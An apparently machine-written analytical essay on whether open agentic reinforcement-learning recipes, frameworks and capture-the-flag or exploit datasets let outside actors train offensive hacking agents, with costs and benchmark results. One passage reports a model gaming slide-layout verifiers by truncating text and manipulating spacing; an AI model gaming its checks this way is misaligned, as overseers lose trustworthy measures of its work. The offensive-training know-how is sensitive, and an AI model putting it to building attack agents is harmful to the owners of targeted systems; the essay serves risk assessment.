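# Do published recipes for training AI agents spread dangerous autonomous capabilities?

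## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands or tool calls and reads the results until a task ends. Developers build agents by taking a model that already predicts text and code well and training it further on multi-step tasks, largely with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Much of the know-how for this further training is public. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than five hundred works and lists the open-source environments, benchmarks and training frameworks that a newcomer can use.

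The methods that train a model to repair software can also train it to break into software, so people disagree about publishing them. Some argue that open recipes let organisations outside the few frontier laboratories build dangerous agents cheaply. Others argue that who can build such agents depends on access to the underlying models and computing power, and that the published instructions change little. Offensive hacking is the main test case, partly because a program can often check whether a break-in worked.

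### From base model to agent

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across very large collections of text and code. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about programming languages and operating systems, but it continues documents rather than pursuing tasks. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers train the model to reproduce examples, which for an agent are mostly successful trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. Training on trajectories from a stronger model is a form of distillation. Zhang and colleagues note that good examples are hard to get in large numbers. Reinforcement learning can get around this shortage because it needs only tasks and a way to score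 them.

Laboratories first applied reinforcement learning to language models to make them helpful and inoffensive. People compared pairs of answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a newer use, in which the model is scored on a checkable outcome, such as whether its code passes tests. The program that checks the outcome is called a verifier. The resettable software setting in which the agent acts and receives its score is called an environment.

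Agentic reinforcement learning applies this to long tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' formal account, training on human preferences is a decision problem with a single step: a prompt goes in, an answer comes out, the answer gets a score. An agent takes a series of actions, each of which may change the environment, and training maximises the expected total reward over the whole series:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

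Here θ stands for the model's parameters, R for the reward that action aₜ earns in situation sₜ, and γ for a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest designs, every reward is zero except the one at the end.

### One training step

Suppose a small calendar program miscounts the days in leap years. The project has automatic tests, and a developer's correct fix is on file. The bug makes a usable task only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The source bugs in *SWE-growth* (2026) meet this condition.

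The training software loads the faulty project into a fresh container and gives the model a description of the bug. The model inspects files, edits code, and runs commands and tests, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes for agents of this type. It then submits a patch. The software repeats this from the same starting point, say eight times. The attempts differ because a language model samples its output partly at random. *FC-SWE* (2026) defines an attempt as running from the project's original state to the verifier's judgement on the patch.

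The verifier then scores each patch. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), it starts from a clean copy of the project, applies only the permitted edits, rebuilds the program and runs the tests. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the tests. A patch that fails a requirement or does not compile earns 0, and in this paper a full repair earns 1.

Say two of the eight attempts succeed, so that the group's average score is 0.25. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) gives pseudocode for what follows, a version of a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

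advantage = own score − group average

The two successes get +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. (*FC-SWE* describes a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others and divides by their spread.) The update then nudges the model's parameters so that the actions in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. In symbols, the direction of the nudge is the average, over attempts, of

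advantage × ∇ log π(actions | what the model had seen)

where π is the probability that the model gave to its own actions. Error messages and other text from the environment do not enter into this; only what the model wrote does. The next batch of tasks starts from the slightly altered model.

The credit is coarse because every action in a successful attempt gets the same +0.75, including the pointless ones. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* makes the related complaint that such a score cannot separate a good decision about where the bug lies from a later edit that breaks the patch. Training on many attempts partly compensates for this. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a published recipe that gives the batch size, learning rate and sequence length. In one of its software-repair stages, each step used 128 tasks with 16 attempts per task, and training typically settled within 40 to 50 steps, or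 roughly 80,000 to 100,000 attempts. That stage scored patches with a second language model because most of the tasks had no runnable environment, so even a detailed recipe may have to work around a missing verifier.

A more important limit is that the model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts fail, because the average and every advantage are then 0. It also learns nothing when all eight succeed, since every advantage is again 0. *RLVE* (2025) addresses this problem by adjusting the difficulty of its tasks during training. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, a quantity that researchers write as pass@16. If it solves the task once in ten thousand tries, the chance is about 0.16%, and nearly all the computing time on that task is wasted. This kind of training therefore depends heavily on what the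 model can already do occasionally. Making such an occasional skill reliable is called elicitation. Researchers dispute how far reinforcement learning also teaches new skills.

The loop does not require a harmless task. A developer can replace the calendar bug with a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which success means retrieving a hidden string, and leave the rest of the training code largely unchanged.

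### What a capable agent takes

In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier names four inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. For agents, it helps to divide these inputs more finely.

| Input | Kind | How an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and code | Know-how | Reads the paper, copies the code |
| Base model | Artefact | Downloads released weights, or pretrains its own |
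| Environments and tasks | Artefact | Downloads released ones, builds the rest |
| Trajectories | Artefact | Downloads them, or records a stronger model at work |
| Compute | Physical resource | Rents or buys GPUs |
| Skilled staff | People | Hires or trains them |

A recipe is the know-how for a particular training run: the algorithm, code, settings, choice of environments and tasks, and order of the stages. A release may also include artefacts, but often only some of them. The difference matters because know-how takes almost no effort to copy, while an artefact that its maker withholds has to be built again. *RLVE* uses 400 environments that its developers engineered by hand. They released the code, so other teams can skip that work. If they had published only a description, other teams would still have to do most of it. GPUs and engineers differ from both recipes and artefacts because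 two teams cannot use the same GPU or engineer at the same time.

The inputs can also substitute for one another. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) credits better pretraining algorithms with a massive fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability. Skill can replace money. In 2022 case studies, summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier estimated that reproducing the language model GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million would take talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With a budget of about $10 million, around four people with a combined two years of full-time experience in training large models would be enough. These figures are rough and old, but they show that which input is the bottleneck depends on how much of the others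 is available.

### The claim that recipes spread dangerous agents

Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing artifact, which can include algorithms and code. In his case studies, he also found an indirect route, which he calls a diffusion cascade. Published datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method sped up the development of models whose own weights stayed closed. The similar worry about agent recipes is that the published parts may be enough to make a hacking agent, even though nobody publishes a finished one.

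For any given actor, the claim needs four premises.

- The recipe is complete enough to follow.
- The actor can buy, rent or build the inputs that the recipe leaves out.
- The agent that results is dangerous outside a training exercise.
- The actor could not have got the same thing more easily, for example by downloading a finished model.

All four must hold at once, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If the agent is harmless, there is little to worry about. If an easier route exists, the danger may be real but have little to do with the recipe.

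The effect of a published recipe also depends on who uses it. An amateur with a laptop will probably be unable to buy the missing inputs, and a frontier laboratory does not need anyone else's recipe. The interesting case is a well-resourced non-frontier actor, meaning an organisation that can rent or own a sizeable GPU cluster and hire engineers but cannot pretrain a frontier model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered a similar actor when they tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse before its release. Their hypothetical adversary has machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but could not train a model of that level from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate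 this adversary, so they assumed it would have a complete recipe.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) come close to asserting the whole chain in their position paper, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They expect attackers with AI expertise to build offensive agents from open-weight models as compute gets cheaper. They also set a low bar for danger, arguing that an agent that can try thousands of targets at little cost needs only a small success rate to be profitable. But they call post-trained offensive agents "underexplored", because most existing systems are general models inside scripted workflows. They also note that realistic attack data are scarce and hard to label, current agents handle specialist security tools poorly, and unfamiliar situations are common. These obstacles count directly against the first two premises. The forecast relies on precedent,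 chiefly the move from scripted to trained agents in software engineering, but that field had plenty of public code and tests to train on.

### The claim that base models and compute decide

The opposing argument is that recipes are public, but a lack of them was never what held people back. Reinforcement learning builds on what a base model can already do occasionally, so the base model largely determines the result. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a strong one. Everyone else needs released weights and the GPUs to train them further, and better recipes don't replace either.

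Three sources support this. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), pretrained knowledge is what makes reinforcement learning's trial and error efficient. In Rethink Priorities' case studies, compute was the main obstacle to developing models like GPT-3, followed by expertise, while datasets and algorithmic insights were not significant obstacles. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on security exercises, it barely improved. Most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, and the researchers suggest that its earlier training as an agent had left little for specialised training to add.

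The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Insights were no obstacle partly because most of them had become public, which fits the view that publication had already removed that barrier. Between GPT-3 and Meta's replication of it two years later, the estimated total compute cost fell from $49 million to $6 million. Cottier attributes part of the fall in the final run's cost to better hardware, and he credits published insights and open-source software with making the replication technically easier. These cases also concern pretraining, which an organisation doesn't have to pay for if it starts from downloaded weights. Even a small compute budget can then improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a budget of eight hours on a single high-end GPU, or the equivalent, and raised an agent's success rate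 on a set of high-school hacking exercises by over 40% relative to its starting rate. However, only one of the five methods they tried trained the model. The others used the computing time for repeated attempts, longer attempts, or better prompts and workflows. The gain is therefore evidence that improving an agent can take little compute, but at most weak evidence about training.

So the disagreement narrows to how much further training adds to a given base model, and how much of that gain an outsider can reproduce from public material. Even if the base-model view is right, dangerous agents still spread through the released weights if open-weight base models are good enough.

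### Marginal uplift, and what would count as evidence

Marginal uplift is what an actor can do with a given resource beyond what it could do with everything else already available:

uplift = capability(everything else + recipe) − capability(everything else)

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked a parallel question about open models, namely how much risk they add relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six analyzed this added risk incompletely. The gap seems to have persisted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, and finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

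It is hard to decide what counts as "everything else". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* shows that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. A good open recipe for training agents might add a lot of risk compared with the technology of 2023 but next to none compared with the open-weight models of 2026. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase looks small and the total goes unnoticed. The problem can be sharper for recipes. If two interchangeable recipes are public, withdrawing either one changes nothing, so each has an uplift of zero, even if the pair together made an attack possible. This measure suits a decision about one release but can badly mislead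 about a general habit of releasing, which is why Wallace and colleagues ask for absolute risk to count alongside it.

The available evidence tests some of the four premises better than others. An inventory of published code, environments and datasets can show little beyond whether a recipe is complete. Training experiments that report their costs help show whether an outsider can buy what the recipe leaves out, but they are evidence of danger only to the extent that their exercises resemble real attacks. Theory and controlled experiments on reinforcement learning test the base-model argument, as does comparing two releases built on the same base, such as the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Research on distillation and on ready-made open-weight models covers the easier routes. The best evidence about danger comes from outside evaluations and reports of real attacks. Those reports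 may also show which attackers train models at all.

The most direct test would give two similar engineering teams the same base model, budget and deadline, but give only one of them the recipe. This borrows the design of an uplift study, which compares a group that has access to a model with a group that does not, according to a definition quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the existing experiments, Wallace and colleagues mainly compared a model before and after training, and Wei and colleagues compared an agent with and without a range of cheap improvements, including training. Neither comparison shows how much a capable team would have worked out without the recipe.

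## What open agent-training recipes contain and what they leave out

By late 2026, several competing software packages for agentic reinforcement learning, called frameworks, are free to download and modify. They are complete, so a team that uses one has less to work out for itself.

### What the frameworks automate

The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) trains its GLM series of open-weight models with the slime framework. The start-up Prime Intellect maintains Prime-RL and the environment-building library Verifiers. ByteDance's research group started verl, which now lists Alibaba's Qwen team, NVIDIA's researchers and several universities among its adopters and contributors. A Berkeley laboratory developed SkyRL with the company Anyscale. Together, these frameworks save a team from writing its own code to run the attempts, manage the sandboxes, and keep the GPUs busy while the model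 changes.

Running the attempts is mostly coordination. The framework loads the current model onto a set of servers, hands out tasks, relays commands and results, and stores the record for scoring. The release notes of verl (2026) describe a single controlling process that schedules attempts, triggers scoring and dispatches the training jobs. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on that model, slime lets an existing agent program call the model servers over an ordinary web interface without changes to the trainer. Prime Intellect's Verifiers gives environments a standard format, in which each one bundles a dataset of tasks, the model's tools and a scoring function. Any environment in this format, including a security exercise, works with Prime-RL.

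Every attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer that the agent can break without consequences. *Sandman* (2026), which draws on 122 production training runs, describes using two per attempt, one for the agent's work and a clean one for grading. Delays become a problem once thousands of sandboxes are open. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the report on Prime Intellect's open model, describes delays of up to 2.5 seconds per command with a straightforward setup of standard container software, which the team then replaced with its own. *Orchard* (2026), an open system based on slime, reports 0.28 seconds per command. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's own platform. According to *ProRL Agent* (2026), this infrastructure often takes more engineering effort than the training algorithm.

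Attempts also differ greatly in length, and a simple training loop spends much of its time waiting for the slowest one. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by splitting the GPUs into two groups. One group keeps generating attempts while the other computes the update and then sends over the new parameters, sometimes in the middle of an attempt. In *MOLT* (2026), this made training 2.4 times faster. The drawback is that the model being updated is no longer quite the model that acted. Senghaas and colleagues correct for this at every token, or word fragment, with a ratio:

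r = probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the model that acted

The training objective multiplies the token's advantage by r if r is between 0.5 and 5, and ignores the token otherwise. The software also discards any attempt generated by more than eight successive versions of the model.

Getting started takes little effort or hardware. Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* installs with one command, and its first example trains a model on a toy task in minutes on one consumer GPU. Prime Intellect says the same software scales to more than 1,000 GPUs. *MOLT* prioritizes simplicity, with a reinforcement-learning core short enough for a researcher or a coding agent to read in full.

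### Two detailed reports compared

A framework provides tools for training but doesn't show what went into a particular model. That information belongs in the model's technical report. The reports for GLM-5 and INTELLECT-3 are two of the most detailed and are useful to compare. GLM-5 is a 744-billion-parameter model from a company that does its own pretraining. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, and Prime Intellect trained it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model that Zhipu had released. The table is based on what each report gives or lists as released.

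| Item | GLM-5 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Equations for the reasoning and agent stages | Equations and working code |
| Code | slime is open; the report describes further parts for agent training | Trainer and environment library released; sandbox system offered as a hosted service |
| Settings | Numbers for the reasoning stage; several agent settings appear only as symbols | Main settings given, but not the final mix of reinforcement-learning tasks |
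| Environments | Over 10,000, described but not listed as released | Released |
| Task sets | Some public sources named; others internal or made with outside annotation firms | Released inside the environments |
| Trajectories | Not listed as released | Supervised examples mostly from named public datasets; reinforcement-learning attempts not listed |
| Intermediate weights | None listed; final model released | None listed; final model released |
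| Failed attempts | A few, mentioned in passing | A few, including a graph of one collapse |
| Compute | Token counts for pretraining; no GPU total for reinforcement learning | 512 H200 GPUs over two months, trial runs included |

The *GLM-5* report gives less detail about agent training than about the earlier stage, which trains reasoning. For the reasoning stage, it gives the number of attempts per group (32), the batch size and the limits on each update. For the agent stage, it uses letters instead of numbers for how many attempts to make per problem, how out of date an attempt may get, and how often to refresh the model that makes the attempts. A competent team could find workable values by trial and error, but would need GPU time for each trial.

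The environments are probably the larger omission, though the report explains how Zhipu's team made them. The team collected real bug reports with their fixes and had software work out how to install and test each project. This yielded over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Another team could follow the same steps, but it would have to pay for the computing and model calls and check the results.

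INTELLECT-3 comes much closer to a complete recipe, but following it would still be expensive. The project used 512 GPUs for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours if they ran around the clock. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1.5 million to $2.2 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical adversary. Each reinforcement learning step used 4,096 attempts and took about 25 minutes on 480 of the GPUs, which is 200 GPU-hours, or about $400 to $600 at the same prices. Repeating only the final run would cost less than the total, since the two months include experiments that a follower could skip.

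### Why the missing parts are expensive

A model learns only from tasks it solves some of the time, so a task set suits only models of a certain strength. For mathematics and science, Zhipu's team kept problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. A team with a weaker or stronger base model would have to filter again. Prime-RL automates part of this by sorting problems during training into easy, normal and hard, according to how often the model solves them, and dropping those that give no training signal. But sorting doesn't help if nobody has written enough hard tasks. Constellation Research reported that Z.ai credited every gain of the later GLM-5.3 to post-training, for which it had widened its range of environments, so the company evidently thinks its task supply matters.

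Verifiers are hard to get right because training rewards whatever passes them. Zhipu's team trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides and scored the layout automatically. The model learned to satisfy the layout checks by cutting off overlong text and manipulating the spacing, which didn't make the slides better, and the team had to rebuild the part of the verifier that measured the rendered page. Senghaas and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their rule-based checker for mathematics rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they added a model to re-examine everything it had marked wrong. For agents that operate websites, the simulated site is also a source of error. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* argues that an environment has to reproduce every layer, from the visible page down to the behaviour of the underlying system.

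Recipes also describe bugs and how to fix them. GLM-5 has a component that picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each point in a text. The fast routines for this selection don't always return the same result for the same input, and using them made the model's performance collapse after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. A slightly slower routine that always returns the same result solved the problem. The fix is trivial once someone knows it, but the sudden drop in performance could have had dozens of causes. Senghaas and colleagues had a related problem. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model can assign quite different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters, and this can crash a run several days in.

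### Tacit knowledge, and what erodes it

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and that is hard to convey in writing. If agent training depends heavily on it, a recipe does little for a team that has never done a large run, because the team won't recognise what is going wrong. Aditya Challapally, who leads post-training research for Microsoft's Copilot agents, writes that large-scale agent training "breaks in ways the literature doesn't prepare you for", even though the algorithms work as described. On a much smaller scale, an enthusiast who trained a small model with Verifiers wrote in Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) that the platform's scattered documentation could intimidate newcomers, and then wrote a walkthrough for them.

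That walkthrough also supports the counterargument that tacit knowledge in this field doesn't stay tacit for long. A public report now describes, in one paragraph, the selection routine that ruined GLM-5's early training. The mismatch between generating and training software is an even better example, because the GLM-5 and INTELLECT-3 teams both dealt with it by adapting the same published technique, IcePop. The two companies also use each other's work. Prime Intellect started from a Zhipu base model, and Zhipu's team trained GLM-5 partly on programming tasks from a dataset that Prime Intellect had published.

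Commercial firms speed this up. Mercor sells training data written by experts, and its guide *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how it trained a 397-billion-parameter open model with SkyRL. The guide concentrates on the infrastructure and the risk-reducing tests that come before the main run, both of which papers usually skip, and Mercor released the full training script. Firms also sell the tasks that open recipes leave out. Mercor reports that in an earlier project, fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on a benchmark of office work. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises training on hosted GPUs with ready-made sandboxes and more than 2,500 environments, up from just over 500 when the INTELLECT-3 report came out. Most of these environments are presumably far simpler than those a frontier laboratory uses.

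These firms have a commercial interest in their claims. Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, promotes the view that reinforcement learning opens frontier AI to companies outside a handful of laboratories. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* reported that Prime Intellect has also said the large laboratories spend millions on environments they keep to themselves, which makes it harder for open projects to compete. Both statements can be true if training tools have become publicly available faster than the best tasks have. The evidence in the technical reports fits that explanation fairly well. A fix to a framework reaches all its users with the next update, but developers have to build good tasks and verifiers anew for each field, including hacking. Unlike people who publish their code, a commercial supplier can also turn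 customers away.

### What outsiders have managed

INTELLECT-3 is the most informative case because it can be compared with a stronger laboratory's work on the same base model. Zhipu post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base to make GLM-4.5-Air. Prime Intellect post-trained the same base model to make INTELLECT-3, which scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues report. The margin was 6.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition (90.8% against 84.6%), and 7.8 points on a set of programming problems, but only about one point on a test of graduate-level science. An outsider with a good recipe, access to GPUs and someone else's base model can therefore match the original developer, at least with a few months' delay.

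However, this doesn't fully apply to agents. None of the six benchmarks tests an agent over many steps, and the team named agentic environments as the focus of its next round of training. Much of the supervised data was reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model, so part of the gain may come from distillation. Prime Intellect also wrote its own framework, so its staff already had the experience whose importance is disputed.

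People who didn't write the software have also used it. The RLVE project used slime, as did P1, a family of models for physics-olympiad problems. The community behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, turned slime into its own framework, vLLM's *Vime* (2026). verl's developers list dozens of outside projects, including TinyZero, which reproduced DeepSeek's published R1-Zero recipe for reasoning tasks. They also report that the company Mind Lab trained a trillion-parameter model on only 64 GPUs by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Endless Terminals used SkyRL with a system that generates command-line training tasks without human annotators, to address the shortage of tasks. In security, the PrivEsc-LLM project trained its model with Prime-RL.

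These projects still trail the leading laboratories despite having access to a framework. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) presents a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that repaired 39.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. Its training cost less than half as much as that of earlier models with similar scores. A few months later, GLM-5 reached 77.8%. Both models were trained with open frameworks, so the lack of one doesn't explain the gap. The models differ in size, base model, training tasks and test conditions, and nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

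Published methods can also fail when other teams use them. Senghaas and colleagues tried GSPO, a published variant of the group-based algorithm, with attempts up to eight steps out of date, and the reward collapsed. They cite two other papers that describe the same collapse. Their test was deliberately harsh and doesn't refute the original results, but it shows that an algorithm that works under some conditions can fail under others. Small differences in software also matter. SkyRL's developers direct anyone who wants to reproduce their first results exactly to a specific past version of the code, and verl's recipes each record the version they need.

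It is hard to estimate from these sources how often outsiders fail. The frameworks' maintainers supply the project lists, and a team whose training run collapsed has no project to add. Even good technical reports mention failures only where they led to a fix. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* gives a fuller account. Its team ran more than 100 controlled experiments on how to choose tasks and examples for supervised fine-tuning of agents, and released the experimental data along with the training sets, the pipeline and the models. Other teams can use that data to see which choices didn't help, without paying to repeat the experiments.

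## Published environments and trajectory datasets for offensive-security agents

A public training framework is of little use for hacking without practice tasks. Most published collections of attack tasks are benchmarks, which researchers built to measure models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the runnable security environments then available and found none that set tasks aside for training.

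The older benchmarks use puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions. NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university-level contest, and Cybench has 40 from four professional ones. CyberGym uses 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, but an agent passes by crashing the program, which does not require taking control of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) presents a harder test, built partly from CyberGym's tasks. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs code without permission.

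| Resource | Built for | Contents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Testing | 100 high-school puzzles | Retrieving the flag |
| NYU CTF Bench | Testing | 200 university-level puzzles | Retrieving the flag |
| Cybench | Testing | 40 professional-level puzzles | Retrieving the flag |
| CyberGym | Testing | 1,507 flaws in real software | Crashing the program |
| ExploitGym | Testing | 898 flaws in real software | Retrieving the flag through the given flaw |
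| ExploitBench | Testing, with training in mind | 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Up to 16 graded capabilities |
| CTF-Dojo | Training | 658 competition puzzles | Retrieving the flag |
| Cyber-Zero | Training | 9,464 simulated trajectories | No live tasks |
| Random-Crypto | Training | 5,000 generated puzzles, plus 50 for testing | Retrieving the flag |

### Training examples from old competitions

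CTF-Dojo is a collection of old security-competition puzzles rebuilt as working targets. Competition organisers rarely keep their servers running, so the puzzles mostly survive as loose files, and an expert can need up to an hour to rebuild one. Zhuo and colleagues, a team largely at Amazon Web Services, automated this work for a public archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. They had DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, write the files that set up an isolated container for each puzzle. This took half a second per puzzle on average, and 650 of the 658 puzzles passed automatic checks in all three trial runs.

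To collect training data, the team then had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the puzzles with a limit of 40 turns per attempt. The models failed at most of them. Adding past competitors' online solutions as hints, with the flags removed, raised Qwen3-Coder's share of solved puzzles from 23.9% to 32.5%. Varying incidental details of the container between attempts raised the number of puzzles DeepSeek-V3 solved, with four attempts at each, from 156 to 217. The two models eventually solved 274 puzzles. The team deleted the hints from the records and kept at most two successes per puzzle, which left 486 trajectories.

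The same group's *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces trajectories without working puzzles. It started from 6,188 written solutions to puzzles from 543 competitions. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the competitor and was given only the puzzle. A second copy, given the written solution and the flag, simulated the computer by generating plausible output for each command, and could add a short hint when the competitor got stuck. The team kept attempts that ended with the correct flag and passed several checks of format and consistency. This produced 9,464 trajectories without running any of their commands on a real system.

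The group fine-tuned the same open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on each dataset. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before security training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, after CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, after Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
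| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |

The gains are large for so little data, especially with CTF-Dojo, where 486 examples added 9.9 points and performance rose almost linearly with the number of examples. Cyber-Zero describes its model in the abstract as "matching" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model is 3.8 points behind. Both trained models beat DeepSeek-V3 overall, mainly because NYU CTF Bench supplies almost 60% of the tasks, but both are ten points behind it on Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so even matching it would have left these agents well short of the frontier.

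Cyber-Zero also reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to repair software. It solved 12.7% of the security tasks, while a general model from the same family solved 23.2%. After training on Cyber-Zero, the software-repair model reached 26.3%. Skill at fixing bugs didn't carry over to attacking programs, at least in small models of that generation, and training on security examples helped where general agent training had not. That may not hold for stronger agents such as gpt-oss, which barely improved in Wallace and colleagues' security training. The value of a security dataset probably depends a good deal on the model being trained.

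CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both train by imitation. Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a natural next step for CTF-Dojo, and its containers already provide the main requirements, a live target and an automatic check of the flag. Cyber-Zero has no live target, but it shows that people can make useful training data from public write-ups of solutions without access to the original environments.

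### Generated puzzles and real software

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduces Random-Crypto, a program that generates new cryptography tasks instead of relying on a finite archive of old competitions. For each task, it picks one of 50 types, draws random keys, encrypts a random flag and adds a short story written by a language model. The team generated 5,000 tasks for training and checked another 50 by hand for testing, then used the easy training tasks to train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Because the program sets every flag, answers can be checked exactly, and the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. However, their range is limited, and many are textbook exercises such as Caesar ciphers and Morse code, which have little to do with breaking into a computer.

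By 2026, more ambitious projects were using real software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) packages 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Its grader gives separate credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Both researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd.

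This partial credit could make a big difference to training on tasks that a model almost never solves. In ExploitGym, which scores only full success, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 completed 4 of 898 tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120. Reinforcement learning on that score would give GLM-5.1 almost nothing to learn from. In ExploitBench it never fully succeeded, but it triggered 13 of the 41 flaws and built some intermediate capabilities on 3. A graded score could reward those attempts and push the model towards the next stage. Lee and Brumley didn't train a model this way, so how far such a model would get is unknown.

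Forty-one flaws are very few for training, but a much larger supply is available commercially. Bugcrowd (2026) announced in May that it was selling "hundreds of thousands" of training environments built from flaws in open-source software, and that leading model developers were already using them. According to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by Brumley, the company delivers up to 10,000 new environments a month. Bugcrowd's marketing links them to ExploitBench: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it."

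These are the seller's own figures, and many of the environments may be near-duplicates or easy. Even if the number of useful environments is much lower, Bugcrowd's customers would have far more material than an outsider can download. Lee and Brumley report that ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source programs, contains a little over 5,000. Outsiders can also build more. SEC-bench (2025) automatically turns public vulnerability reports into containers with a working check, much as CTF-Dojo does for puzzles, and publishes the resulting dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

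### How a test set becomes a training set

Testing an agent and training it by reinforcement learning both start with scored attempts at a task, but training then uses the scores to update the model. A benchmark that has an automatic verifier and can be reset therefore needs only some code to connect it to the training software before it can be used as a training environment.

In ExploitGym, the agent can ask a control server to restore the target, and each target contains a freshly generated flag. Lee and Brumley observe that developers increasingly use benchmarks as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, and they designed ExploitBench for both evaluation and training. They avoided using a language model as the judge partly because inconsistent scores add noise to training.

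*SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) has already used fewer than 200 CyberGym tasks to improve an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, raising its success at reproducing flaws from 38% to 55%. The method left the model's weights unchanged and had the model rewrite the agent's instructions based on the agent's failures. Someone with an open-weight model could use the same scores to change the weights, but Ullah and colleagues consider this often impractical for security because environments are expensive to build and limited in variety.

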